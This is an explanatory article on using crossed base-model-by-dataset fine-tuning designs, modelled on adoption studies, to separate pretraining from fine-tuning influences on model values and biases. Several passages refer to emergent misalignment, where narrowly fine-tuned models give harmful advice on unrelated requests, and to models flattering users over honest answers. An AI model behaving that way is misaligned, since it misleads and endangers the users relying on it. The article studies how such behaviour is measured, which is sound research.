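# Fine-tuning one base model on different datasets as a cross-fostering design

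## What is a cross-fostering design, and what would one look like for language models?

A cross-fostering design is an experiment in which researchers give offspring to parents other than their own to rear. Geneticists use it with animals to separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing, which are hard to tell apart when parents raise their own young. Psychologists use adoption as a looser version of this design in humans.

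AI researchers can run this kind of experiment on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns first from an enormous body of general text, then from much smaller, chosen sets of examples. Because the model is a file of numbers, researchers who have the file can copy it, train each copy on different examples and compare the results. They can also train several models with different origins on the same examples. Together, the two comparisons give evidence about how much a model's values, meaning the priorities in its answers, come from the general text and how much from the later training in which a company tries to shape them.

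### Birth and upbringing in adoption studies

Parents usually both pass on their genes and raise their children, so a child may resemble them for either reason. A cross-fostering design separates these influences. For example, an experimenter with a timid strain of mice and a bold one can swap half of each litter at birth, so that some pups of each strain are raised by mothers of their own strain and some by mothers of the other. If timid-strain pups stay timid when raised by bold mothers, the difference between the strains was present before the swap. If they grow up as bold as their foster siblings, the difference came from rearing. Usually both contribute, and comparing the four groups lets the experimenter measure how much.

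Psychologists have to rely on adoptions that have already happened, and many of them work with correlations. In *A Critical Analysis of IQ Studies of Adopted Children*, Richardson and Norgate (2006) explain the reasoning before they criticize it: a birth mother shares genes but no home with the child she gave up, while an adoptive mother shares a home but no genes. In the Texas Adoption Project, one of the American studies they review, children's IQs correlated at 0.31 with those of their birth mothers and at 0.12 with those of their adoptive mothers.

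Other studies compare averages. In *Family environment and the malleability of cognitive ability*, Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues (2015) searched Swedish registers for sets of full brothers in which at least one was raised by his birth parents and at least one by adoptive parents. In the 436 sets they found, the adopted brothers' IQ scores, taken from the military conscription exam, were 4.41 points higher on average. When the adoptive parents were less educated than the birth parents by two or more steps on a five-point scale, the adopted brother scored 3.8 points lower than the brother who stayed at home. Another Swedish study, *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, used the same method to study conduct and found that the rate of criminal conviction was about a third lower among adopted children than among full siblings who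 stayed with the birth parents.

Correlations and averages can seem to contradict each other, even within one study. Kendler and colleagues cite an American study by Skodak and Skeels that followed adopted children to age thirteen. The children's IQs correlated at 0.31 with those of their birth parents and not detectably with those of their adoptive parents, yet the children averaged about 108, while the tested birth mothers had averaged 85.7. Critics later showed that the mothers' scores were almost certainly too low, which shrinks the gain but doesn't remove the apparent contradiction. Both results can be true because moving every child to a better-off home can raise all their scores while the differences among the children still follow their birth parents. Similarly, later training may push every language model a long way in one direction without changing their order. A researcher could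 then credit only the early training or only the later training, depending on whether they looked at just the order or just the average.

### The French study with all four groups

Most adoptions move children from poorer homes to richer ones, so most adoption studies lack children born to well-off parents and adopted by poor families. Capron and Duyme (1989), in *Assessment of effects of socio-economic status on IQ*, argued that the earlier, incomplete designs could not show whether a poor home lowers the IQ of children from well-off parents, whether the birth parents' status matters at all, or whether the effect of the home depends on that status. To answer these questions, they needed children from the missing group, who are very rare.

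They found eight, in a sample of 38 French adoptees. They took both sets of parents from the extremes. Among the adoptive families, high status meant a profession and 14 to 23 years of education; low status meant unskilled or semi-skilled work, or farming, and five to eight years of education. The children took a standard IQ test, with these averages:

| | High-status adoptive parents | Low-status adoptive parents |
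|---|---|---|
| **High-status birth parents** | 119.6 (10 children) | 107.5 (8 children) |
| **Low-status birth parents** | 103.6 (10 children) | 92.4 (10 children) |

Averaging along the rows gives 113.55 for children of high-status birth parents and 98.00 for the others, a difference of 15.55 points. Averaging down the columns gives 111.60 for children in high-status homes and 99.95 for those in low-status homes, a difference of 11.65. (A news report in Education Week (1989) attached the larger figure to the home and the smaller to birth, which the four averages show to be the wrong way round.)

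The table also lets us check whether the difference associated with the adoptive home depends on the birth parents. Children of high-status birth parents scored 12.1 points higher in high-status homes than in low-status ones, and children of low-status birth parents scored 11.2 points higher. The gap between these two differences, which statisticians call an interaction, is 0.9 of a point. Capron and Duyme reported no evidence of an interaction, but their study could have missed one as large as the effect of the home itself. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points in the general population, so with eight to ten children in a cell, the standard error of this gap is close to ten points. Richardson and Norgate argue that adoption studies in general have samples too small to detect interactions, and that researchers then assume there are none.

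The effect of upbringing has no fixed size, because it depends on which upbringings the researcher compares. Children in homes from the two ends of French society differed by eleven or twelve points. The Swedish brothers differed by less than half as much, which Kendler and colleagues attribute partly to the two kinds of family in their sample not being very different.

### How developers train a language model

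Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer shows a neural network trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. The network contains billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may respond to a question with more questions, because the text it learned from includes lists of questions.

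Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example requests with good responses and trains the model to imitate them. A few thousand examples can be enough to make a base model behave like an assistant. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one marked. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on these pairs to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. An older method uses a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a score instead of text. The developer trains it to score the better response in each pair higher. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the main model to write responses that earn high scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards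 for its own attempts. Because a reward model starts as a language model, it has its own origin, and researchers can cross-foster it like any other language model.

Running many fine-tunes of a large model is expensive, so experimenters often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix *W*, LoRA might train a 4,096 × 16 matrix *B* and a 16 × 4,096 matrix *A*, then add *BA* to *W*. That makes about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. But because LoRA limits how the weights can change, it may leave the model closer to its origin than full training would, and so make origins look more important than they are.

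### What a value is when a model has it

Researchers measure a model's expressed values, meaning the priorities that show in its answers or its scores on a stated test, because nobody can read its values directly from its weights. They use several kinds of test.

The simplest measure is a questionnaire. The researcher asks the model whether a rich country should take more refugees, or how important obedience is in a child, and records the answers over many questions and wordings. Another kind of test puts two goals in conflict. For example, a user wants reassurance about a business plan that will probably fail, and the researcher counts how often the model gives an honest answer over a comforting one. Reward models don't write answers, but they can score any text, so a researcher can give them single words such as "freedom" or "loyalty" as responses to a question and see which score higher.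 A researcher can also measure how often a model behaves harmfully, for example the share of ordinary requests it answers with dangerous advice. This measure matters most for experiments with narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on one limited task or topic, such as code with hidden security holes. After training on such code, some models behave harmfully on requests unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

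These tests may not agree. A model may rate honesty highly on a questionnaire and still flatter the user with the business plan, so a finding on one test that values come from pretraining may not hold on another. This is less of a problem for IQ, because different IQ tests correlate.

### Crossing models with datasets

Comparing two companies' chatbots is like comparing children raised by their own parents. Each company trains its own base model on its own post-training data, so any difference between the chatbots could come from either the base model or the data. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that swaps the post-training data between the base models. The parts of that experiment correspond roughly to the parts of an adoption study. In the table, "starting model" means the model the experimenter fine-tunes, whether or not it has already had some post-training.

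| Adoption study | Language-model experiment | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Birth parents | Starting model | It has already learned from text; it is no genome |
| Adoptive family | Fine-tuning dataset | A fixed dataset does not react to the model |
| Accidents of one upbringing | Random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the first values of any new weights | Seeds cover only accidents within training |
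| Age at adoption | Amount of post-training the starting model has already had | Post-training may have aimed at the very trait under test |
| Siblings in different homes | Copies of one model on different datasets | Copies are identical; siblings are not |

The last row describes half of a cross-fostering design, which trains one base model on many datasets. It shows how far training data can move that model. Without a second model for comparison, it doesn't measure the base model's own contribution or show whether another model would have moved as far. The opposite half trains many starting models on one dataset. It shows how much the models still differ after the same training, but not whether those differences would also remain after training on another dataset.

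A full crossed design trains every starting model on every dataset. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used one in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out where models get their cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists have found in people. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, which are collections of example requests and responses. They ran each combination with three random seeds, producing twelve fine-tuned models. The effects are calculated as in the French table. The base effect is the average difference between models with different starting models, over the same datasets, like the 15.55 points for birth. The data effect is the average difference between models with different training data, over the same starting models, like the 11.65 points for the home. The interaction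 is the part of the result that depends on the particular pairing of starting model and dataset. To judge whether any of these is more than chance, we compare it with seed variation, the spread among runs that share both model and data.

A base effect includes everything that happened before the exchange. In the French study, the advantage of being born to high-status parents might come partly from care during pregnancy as well as from genes, as a short report in Education Week noted. Richardson and Norgate add the mother's nutrition, hormones and stress as possible influences. Similarly, OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. OLMo has 7 billion weights and T5 has 11 billion, and their architectures differ. A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same model on different bodies of text and then fine-tune every version identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but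 decided it was too costly.

### What the model experiment does better

Copies of a model share every weight, whereas full siblings share about half of the genes that vary between people. Adoption studies also face the problem of selective placement, because agencies tend to place a child with a family that seems to suit what they know of the birth parents. Richardson and Norgate find strong signs of this in the Texas project and in another in Minnesota. Selective placement can make a child's resemblance to the birth parents look inherited when part of it comes from the home. Friedman, in *Nature vs Nurture*, describes one exception, an agency that assigned Korean-American adoptees to families at random between 1970 and 1980. A full crossed design for models rules out selective placement because every starting model is fine-tuned on every dataset.

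Adoption agencies also turn down unsuitable parents. In the Colorado Adoption Project, the adoptive families came from the top third of the American population by socio-economic status. When homes are that similar, the home will seem unimportant even if a very different one would have a large effect. An experimenter can fine-tune language models on datasets as extreme as the question requires, such as thousands of examples of bad medical advice.

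A researcher can also easily repeat the experiment by fine-tuning the same base model with a different random seed. Nobody can bring up the same child twice, so an adoption study can separate the effect of a home from the accidents of one childhood only by averaging over many children. The researcher can also test a model before fine-tuning it, whereas nobody can measure a newborn's IQ. This test is of limited use, because a base model often cannot follow the instructions in it. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the OLMo base model scored 0.00 and its original fine-tuned version scored 0.53. The base model may have lacked the bias, or it may have had the bias but been unable to show it.

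Another advantage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a fixed dataset is that the model can't influence the data it trains on. In families, a curious child draws more conversation out of its parents, so part of what looks like the effect of upbringing begins with the child. *Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors* tests for this effect in an adoption study. Reinforcement learning lacks this advantage because the model learns from its own attempts. Two different starting models will soon be learning from different text, even with the same requests and the same reward model.

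The same study points to another way that birth and adoptive influences can mix, which is contact between adopted children and their birth parents. Something similar happens with language models, because many fine-tuning datasets contain text that other language models wrote. ShareGPT, a popular one, consists of users' conversations with ChatGPT. If the model that wrote the examples is related to the model that learns from them, the birth family has in effect helped shape the adoptive environment.

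### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious mismatch is in the first row of the table. Unlike a genome, a base model is already the product of learning from data. Its pretraining text includes millions of opinions about refugees, along with sermons, court judgments, internet quarrels and a good deal of writing about how AI systems behave. A large base effect would therefore mean that the early, massive learning in pretraining outweighed the later, lighter learning in post-training, which is no evidence that anything in the model is innate. A developer who disliked the result could in principle change the pretraining text, whereas a parent can't change a child's genes.

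The timing of the exchange also matters. In the adoption study that found evocative effects, children joined their new families six days after birth on average, so the first home had little time to affect them. Later adoptions are harder to interpret because children bring the effects of their first home with them. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reviews studies of children who left institutions for families. In these studies, children who were older at adoption generally had lower IQs later. None of the studies assigned children at random, so age at adoption may also reflect other differences, such as which children families chose first.

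A starting model that has already been post-trained is like a child adopted late. Its developer may have spent months teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, sound modest and avoid taking sides in politics. If two such models still differ after the same fine-tuning, the difference may come from pretraining or from this earlier post-training, and statistical analysis of the results can't determine which. Experimenters can address this by also using the base model from the same family as a starting model. Many skip this step, understandably, because the post-trained versions are the ones people use and can answer test questions from the start.

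There are also few base models to serve as birth parents. Pretraining a capable model costs millions of dollars, so experimenters use the few that companies and institutes have released, and these are not independent of one another. Models in the same family, which may come in five or six sizes, share most of their pretraining text, and different developers draw on the same public crawls of the web. For many purposes, ten base models from three families are therefore closer to three independent models than to ten.

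Each row of the French table holds children from several birth families, so the 15.55-point difference is rough evidence about high-status and low-status parents as groups. In a two-by-two experiment with language models, each row holds a single starting model. Using more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the difference between those two models, but only testing more base models, preferably from other developers, could show whether that difference is typical.

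## How does a crossed experiment divide a trait between base model and fine-tuning data?

Suppose a researcher has two base models, A and B, and fine-tunes a copy of each on each of two datasets. The researcher then gives the four fine-tuned models 100 requests like the one about the failing business plan, and counts how often each gives an honest answer over a comforting one. The scores here are invented:

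| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 62 | 50 | 56 |
| **Model B** | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| **Average** | 52 | 44 | 48 |

The standard way to divide up a table like this is the analysis of variance, which treats every score as a sum:

score = grand mean + base effect + data effect + interaction + seed variation

The grand mean, the average of all the scores, is 48. Model A averages 56 and model B averages 40, so their base effects relative to the grand mean are +8 and −8, a difference of 16 points. The data effects are +4 for dataset 1 and −4 for dataset 2. If the base and data effects simply added, A would score 48 + 8 + 4 = 60 on dataset 1. It scores 62, and the extra 2 points are the interaction. The same subtraction gives −2 for A on dataset 2, −2 for B on dataset 1 and +2 for B on dataset 2. Because of the interaction, switching datasets changes A's score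 by 12 points and B's by only 4.

For now, we assume that each score in the table is an average over enough runs that the seeds don't affect it.

To turn the effects into shares, the researcher squares them, which gives 64 for the base models, 16 for the data and 4 for the interaction. These add up to 84, the variance of the four scores (their average squared distance from 48). The base share is 64/84, or 76%, the data share is 19% and the interaction share is 5%. The squares add up to the variance only because the design is balanced, with every model trained on every dataset equally often. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so the base effect is twice the data effect in points but has four times the share.

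Geneticists use the same calculation to divide a trait between genotype and environment. Lewontin (2006) gives the classic warning about it in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, where he asks the reader to imagine two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. Pretraining and fine-tuning are like mixing the mortar and laying the bricks, so nobody can divide A's score of 62 into points from each. The analysis of variance instead divides the differences among the four scores.

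### Why one run per combination is not enough

If we drop the assumption about seeds and suppose that runs of the same combination have a variance of 9, a typical run lands about 3 points from that combination's average. The total variance of single runs becomes 93, of which 69% comes from the base models, 17% from the data, 4% from the interaction and 10% from the seeds.

The researcher can calculate these four shares only by repeating runs. With one run per combination, the researcher has four scores from which to estimate the grand mean, the base effect, the data effect and the interaction. Four estimates will always fit four scores exactly, so the researcher can't separate seed variation from the effects. In this example, the interaction estimated from single runs would have a standard error of 1.5 points, so an estimate of 2 would be weak evidence of any interaction. With three runs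 per combination, the standard error falls to about 0.9, and the researcher can also measure seed variation directly by comparing runs that share both model and data.

The same noise affects the estimated base and data effects, but it distorts them less because they are larger. On average, the variance among estimated effects equals the variance among the true effects plus the variance due to estimation error, so the researcher should subtract the error variance before comparing sources of variation (Gelman, 2005, *Analysis of variance*). Without this subtraction, the estimated squared interaction from single runs in our example would average 2.25 even if the true interaction were zero.

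Adding more models and datasets doesn't separate interaction from seed variation if each combination is run only once. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight starting models, all already instruction-tuned, on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They ran each combination once, producing 104 fine-tuned models. Estimating a grand mean, the base effects and the data effects uses up 20 of the 104 degrees of freedom. The other 84 contain both interaction and seed variation, and only an extra assumption can separate them. The statistician John Tukey proposed assuming that the interaction is proportional to the product of the two main effects. A test based on this assumption would detect, for example, that high-scoring models also react most strongly to the choice of dataset, but it would miss an interaction peculiar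 to one pairing.

Confidence intervals can hide this gap. Domingues and colleagues give each model an interval for its average shift towards misaligned behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The interval for Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's open models, runs only from 0.213 to 0.225. They calculated it by resampling their more than 3,000 test questions, and they point out that it leaves out variation between training seeds. The average from another set of fine-tuning runs could easily fall outside it.

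Gelman describes the same problem in an industrial experiment. Engineers test four treatments on five machines each and take six measurements on each machine. Each treatment then has thirty measurements, but if the machines differ, the engineers have to estimate the uncertainty about a treatment from the variation among its five machines. In the model experiment, the fine-tuning runs correspond to the machines and the test questions to the measurements. More questions give a better estimate of how one fine-tuned model behaves, but no information about how another run would turn out.

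The size of seed variation depends on the trait. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, identical except for the seed. Their average test scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and their scores on the logic part were 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0. That spread was larger than the effect of any change the experimenters made to the data or the training recipe. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek. The weakest run also failed to write the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting failures may explain some of its apparent loss of ability. Such failures could also distort results on a values questionnaire that expects a letter or a number.

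Itzhak and colleagues found the same unevenness in cognitive biases. Some were stable across seeds, while others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. A researcher therefore can't measure seed variation on a convenient trait, such as general knowledge, and assume it applies to values.

### What half of the design measures

A researcher who had only model A would see scores of 62 and 50, and would conclude that dataset 1 produces 12 more honest answers than dataset 2 in this model. Measured from A's own average, the data effects would be ±6, which combines the average effect of ±4 across both models with the ±2 interaction. A researcher who had only model B would find data effects of ±2.

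Neither researcher could calculate a share for pretraining. Every run used the same base model, so the data share would be 100%, apart from seeds, however much or little pretraining mattered.

The problem is reversed when a researcher fine-tunes two base models on only one dataset. The models differ by 20 points with dataset 1 and by 12 with dataset 2, but the base share is 100% either way because the researcher never varied the data. That share is therefore no evidence that the base model matters more than the data.

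### A share depends on which models and datasets are in the experiment

The researcher now replaces dataset 2 with dataset 3, which consists of thousands of conversations in which an assistant praises every plan it is shown. After training on it, A gives 30 honest answers and B gives 18. The scores on dataset 1 are still 62 and 42. The grand mean falls to 38, and the effects change as follows:

| | Datasets 1 and 2 | Datasets 1 and 3 |
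|---|---|---|
| **Base effect** | ±8 (76%) | ±8 (24%) |
| **Data effect** | ±4 (19%) | ±14 (74%) |
| **Interaction** | ±2 (5%) | ±2 (2%) |

The models are the same and still differ by 16 points on average, but the base share has dropped from about three quarters to about one quarter because the researcher chose a more extreme dataset. Choosing two less similar base models would raise the base share again. Capron and Duyme made both kinds of choice when they took both the biological and the adoptive parents from the extremes of French society.

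So a statement such as "pretraining explains 76% of the variation in honesty" is incomplete without the base models and datasets that were compared. Lewontin calls the analysis of variance local for this reason. A genetic component can be small because genes have little effect on the trait or because the individuals in the sample share the genes that matter, and the analysis can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, when the fine-tuning datasets are alike, a small data effect doesn't show that fine-tuning data has little influence on the trait. Adoption studies have the same problem when the adoptive homes are similar.

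The data share does not predict how much the variance would fall if every developer used the same data. Lewontin criticises interpreting shares of genetic and environmental variance this way. In the first invented table, the data share is 19% and the four scores have a variance of 84. If every developer switched to dataset 1, the scores would be 62 and 42, and the variance would rise to 100, because the models differ more on that dataset. If everyone switched to dataset 2 instead, the variance would fall to 36.

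The number of base models also limits the conclusion. Gelman distinguishes between how much the items in an experiment differ and how much new items of the same kind would differ. Two base models give a very imprecise estimate of the second quantity. If we assume that base effects are normally distributed and that the experiment measured both exactly, the best estimate of their standard deviation is about 11 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to about 360 points, on a test with a maximum score of 100. With ten unrelated base models, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

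### A large base share does not make values hard to change

In the experiment with datasets 1 and 2, the base share was high, at 76%, because the datasets were fairly similar. Fine-tuning on a less similar dataset can still change honesty a lot. Training the same two models on dataset 3 instead of dataset 1 lowered A's honesty score from 62 to 30 and B's from 42 to 18. A still scored higher than B, but lower than B had scored after dataset 1.

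Lewontin treats the genetic version of this inference as a fallacy. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. He points out that a trait with a heritability of 1.0 could still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, nobody could treat inborn errors of metabolism. In phenylketonuria, the best-known of these, a genetic fault stops the body from breaking down one component of protein. The untreated condition damages the brain, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents the damage.

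Geneticists plot the trait that one genotype produces in each environment as a line called a norm of reaction. *Norm of Reaction*, a university course page, describes two genotypes whose lines are parallel. Their ranking is the same in every environment and heritability is close to 1.0 within each one, yet moving from one environment to the other changes the trait in both genotypes. For language models, each line would represent one base model, with the fine-tuning datasets on the horizontal axis. A large base-model effect would put the lines far apart, but their slopes would show the effect of the data, which could still be large or small.

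Part of the effect of fine-tuning may not appear in the shares. Suppose that ten datasets all raise every model's honesty by about 30 points. The shared rise goes into the grand mean, which the analysis subtracts before it calculates any shares. Only the differences between models and the small differences between datasets remain, so the base share could be above 90% even though fine-tuning had made every model much more honest. Similarly, in the adoption puzzle, every child gains from a better home, but the children's order still follows their birth parents.

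Testing the models before fine-tuning would show the shared rise, provided they can take the test. The researcher could then analyse changes instead of final scores, but this choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose that A scored 60 before fine-tuning and B scored 40. On dataset 1 both models rise by 2 points; on dataset 2 A falls by 10 and B by 2. Switching from final scores to changes leaves the data effects at ±4 and the interaction at ±2, but shrinks the base effect from ±8 to ±2. For the same four fine-tuned models, the base share drops from 76% to 17%, and the data share rises from 19% to 67%. This happens because the base effect now measures how much more one model's score changed than the other's, rather than how much the models differ after training.

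In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on small instruction datasets and reported mainly on a grid of ten models by ten datasets. They tested abilities such as mathematics and coding, not values. They also mapped 757 fine-tuned models by the probabilities the models gave to test text, a method that compares overall resemblance instead of calculating shares. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data. But the models had a good deal in common in how far each dataset raised or lowered each test score from the base model's starting point. Five underlying patterns accounted for more than 90% of the variation in these changes.

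The two analyses used different measurements, so the contrast between them isn't only one of final state against change. Still, someone who saw only the map would conclude that the base model settles nearly everything, when the changes show how much the choice of dataset matters. Harada and colleagues also found what looks like considerable interaction between model and dataset. Two datasets that had similar effects on one model could have unrelated or opposite effects on another.

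### Interaction depends on the scale

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring its size assumes that a one-point change means the same thing at both ends of the scale. This is doubtful for percentages, because a model that is already honest 95% of the time can improve by only 5 points, however effective the training.

Reinforcement learning provides an example that we can work out exactly. Developers often reward a model for good answers while penalising it for drifting away from its starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the old one and grows as the probabilities diverge. Training then aims to maximise

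average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result. Making an answer more probable earns its reward but costs β times the logarithm of how much its probability has grown, plus a constant. At the optimum this balance must be equal for all answers, because otherwise the model could do better by shifting probability from one answer to another. Rearranging gives

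log(new probability) = log(old probability) + reward/β + a constant

or, without the logarithms, a new probability proportional to the old probability × exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of beliefs, with the pretrained model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other, therefore change by the difference between the two answers' rewards, divided by β. This change is the same for every base model if the reward and the penalty are the same. The contributions of the base model and the reward then add on the log-odds scale, with no interaction.

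An interaction between base model and training can appear on the percentage scale even when there is none on the odds scale. If model A gives the honest answer 80% of the time (odds of 4:1) and model B gives it 50% of the time (1:1), a reward that triples the odds takes A to 12:1, or 92%, and B to 3:1, or 75%. A's odds are still four times B's, but the gap in percentages has shrunk from 30 points to 17. A researcher who looked only at the percentages might report that training had removed almost half of the difference between the base models, and that B was more responsive.

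A third scale gives a third answer. Domingues and colleagues divide each model's rise in misaligned behaviour by the room it had left to rise, so that a model going from 60% to 80% has moved halfway to the maximum. They have a sensible reason, which is that some behaviours, such as deception, were already common before fine-tuning, and they also report the unadjusted differences. Here is what happens when we apply their formula to the rise in honesty:

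| | Before | After | Rise in points | Rise as a share of the room left | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% | 92% | 12 | 62% | 3 |
| **Model B** | 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 3 |

B responded more in percentage points, A responded more as a share of the remaining distance to 100%, and they responded equally in odds. All three comparisons are valid, but a claim that one model is more susceptible than another needs to specify the scale, especially if the models started at different levels.

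The formula can also express a base effect in the same units as a reward. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use it in reverse to calculate the reward that would turn any given model into another. By this calculation, A is equivalent to a copy of B that has already received some extra reward for honesty. Giving both models the same new reward, however large, preserves this difference. But both may end up above 99% honest, and few tests could then detect it.

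*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that algorithms such as PPO only approximate this objective. The result is also exact only for two particular answers, whereas "honest answers" are a large class. If the reward favours some honest answers over others, a model that already tended to give the favoured ones will gain more, which creates an interaction even in log-odds. Plain supervised fine-tuning has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of responses in the dataset, whatever the starting model. With enough examples and training, the gap between A and B should therefore close on any scale, at least for requests like those in the dataset. How much of the gap remains after a realistic amount of training has to be measured experimentally.

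Other fields have long dealt with the problem of scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper on why people find repeated statements more believable, explains that two influences can add on one scale and interact on another. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* says that in genetics, if two influences add on one scale, any non-linear rescaling will produce an interaction, given enough data to detect it. But it also identifies interactions that no order-preserving rescaling can remove, which occur when a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another.

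For language models, the equivalent would be a dataset that made A more honest and B less honest. If this result held across enough seeds to rule out chance, it wouldn't depend on the choice of scale. The interaction in the first invented table is weaker evidence. Both models score higher on dataset 1 than on dataset 2, and A scores higher than B on both, so a scale that compressed the higher scores by the right amount would remove the interaction.

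## When instruction data are swapped between models, which resemblance is stronger?

Swapping instruction datasets between two base models lets researchers compare each fine-tuned model with models that share only its base model and with models that share only its instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues, who call the swap cross-tuning, found that models' cognitive biases are more alike when they share a base model than when they share instruction data. Their published scores support this, but the margin is small, and the random seed matters more than either the base model or the data.

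### How the swap worked

OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language-processing tasks into single instructions with answers. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on both datasets. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2, while keeping its mix of tasks. To save computing power, they used LoRA with larger added matrices than usual. They checked this shortcut by training each model on its original dataset and comparing the result with the developers' version. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the new versions improved on the base model by at least 85% as much as the developers' versions had.

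Thirty of the 32 biases came from a set of tests about management decisions, with 1,000 tests for each bias. In each test, the model answers a question in a neutral form and in a form that tends to bias people. In the test for anchoring, for example, the model decides what share of its equipment to give to a new project. In the biasing version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger answer, with a positive sign if the model shifts in the direction people do. A model that allocates 50% without the anchor and 70% with it scores 20/70, or 0.29. A score of 0 means no bias, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction.

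The other two biases are belief bias and the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more on average. Their scores measure how much more often a model picks the biased option in one set of questions than in a matched set.

### Comparing whole patterns of bias

A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, a point in 32-dimensional space where models with similar biases lie close together. Itzhak and colleagues grouped these points by base model and then by instruction dataset, and measured how well each grouping fitted.

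Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the other models in its own group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

(*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight groups that lie far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups hardly differ.

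| | Grouped by base model | Grouped by instruction data | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One score per bias** | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| **One score per scenario** | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

The second row uses a longer vector, with separate scores for 200 business scenarios in each of the thirty management biases. Itzhak and colleagues compared each grouping with 100 random shuffles of the labels. Grouping by base model did better than at least 95 of the shuffles in both rows, while grouping by data did so only in the second. They also ran K-means, an algorithm that divides points into groups without using the labels. On the longer vectors, its two groups matched the two base models with two exceptions.

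So the models group more clearly by base model than by instruction data, but all of these silhouettes are close to zero. The distances behind them are easier to interpret. When each model is described by one score per bias, two models from different base models were 1.33 apart on average, about 12% farther than two from the same base model, which were 1.18 apart. Models with different instruction data were only about 4% farther apart than models with the same data.

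### What the individual biases show

Itzhak and colleagues published the scores of all twelve fine-tuned models. Here are four of the biases, averaged over the three seeds:

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framing effect** | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| **Belief bias, valid arguments** | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| **Loss aversion** | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
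| **Information bias** | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Across all 32 biases, the base model had a larger effect than the instruction data for 18 and a smaller effect for 13, with one tie. The framing effect, a change of answer when only the wording changes (such as "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality"), followed the base model almost perfectly. So did belief bias, which was negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs. Loss aversion followed the instruction data. Information bias, the habit of seeking information that can't affect the decision, was strong in only one of the four combinations of base model and data.

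The analysis of variance from the previous section can be applied to each bias and the results added together:

| | Share of variation among the twelve runs | After correcting for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 20% | 12% |
| **Instruction data** | 13% | 6% |
| **Interaction** | 11% | 4% |
| **Random seed** | 56% | 78% |

The second column subtracts the error variance, as in the previous section. The base share is then about twice the data share, which matches the ranking that Itzhak and colleagues found. But more than three quarters of the variation comes from neither the base model nor the data. For example, when OLMo was fine-tuned on Tulu-2, the three seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

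The silhouettes are so low because even two runs with the same base model and data, differing only in the seed, are typically a little over 1 apart. Sharing only a base model could therefore never have produced tight groups.

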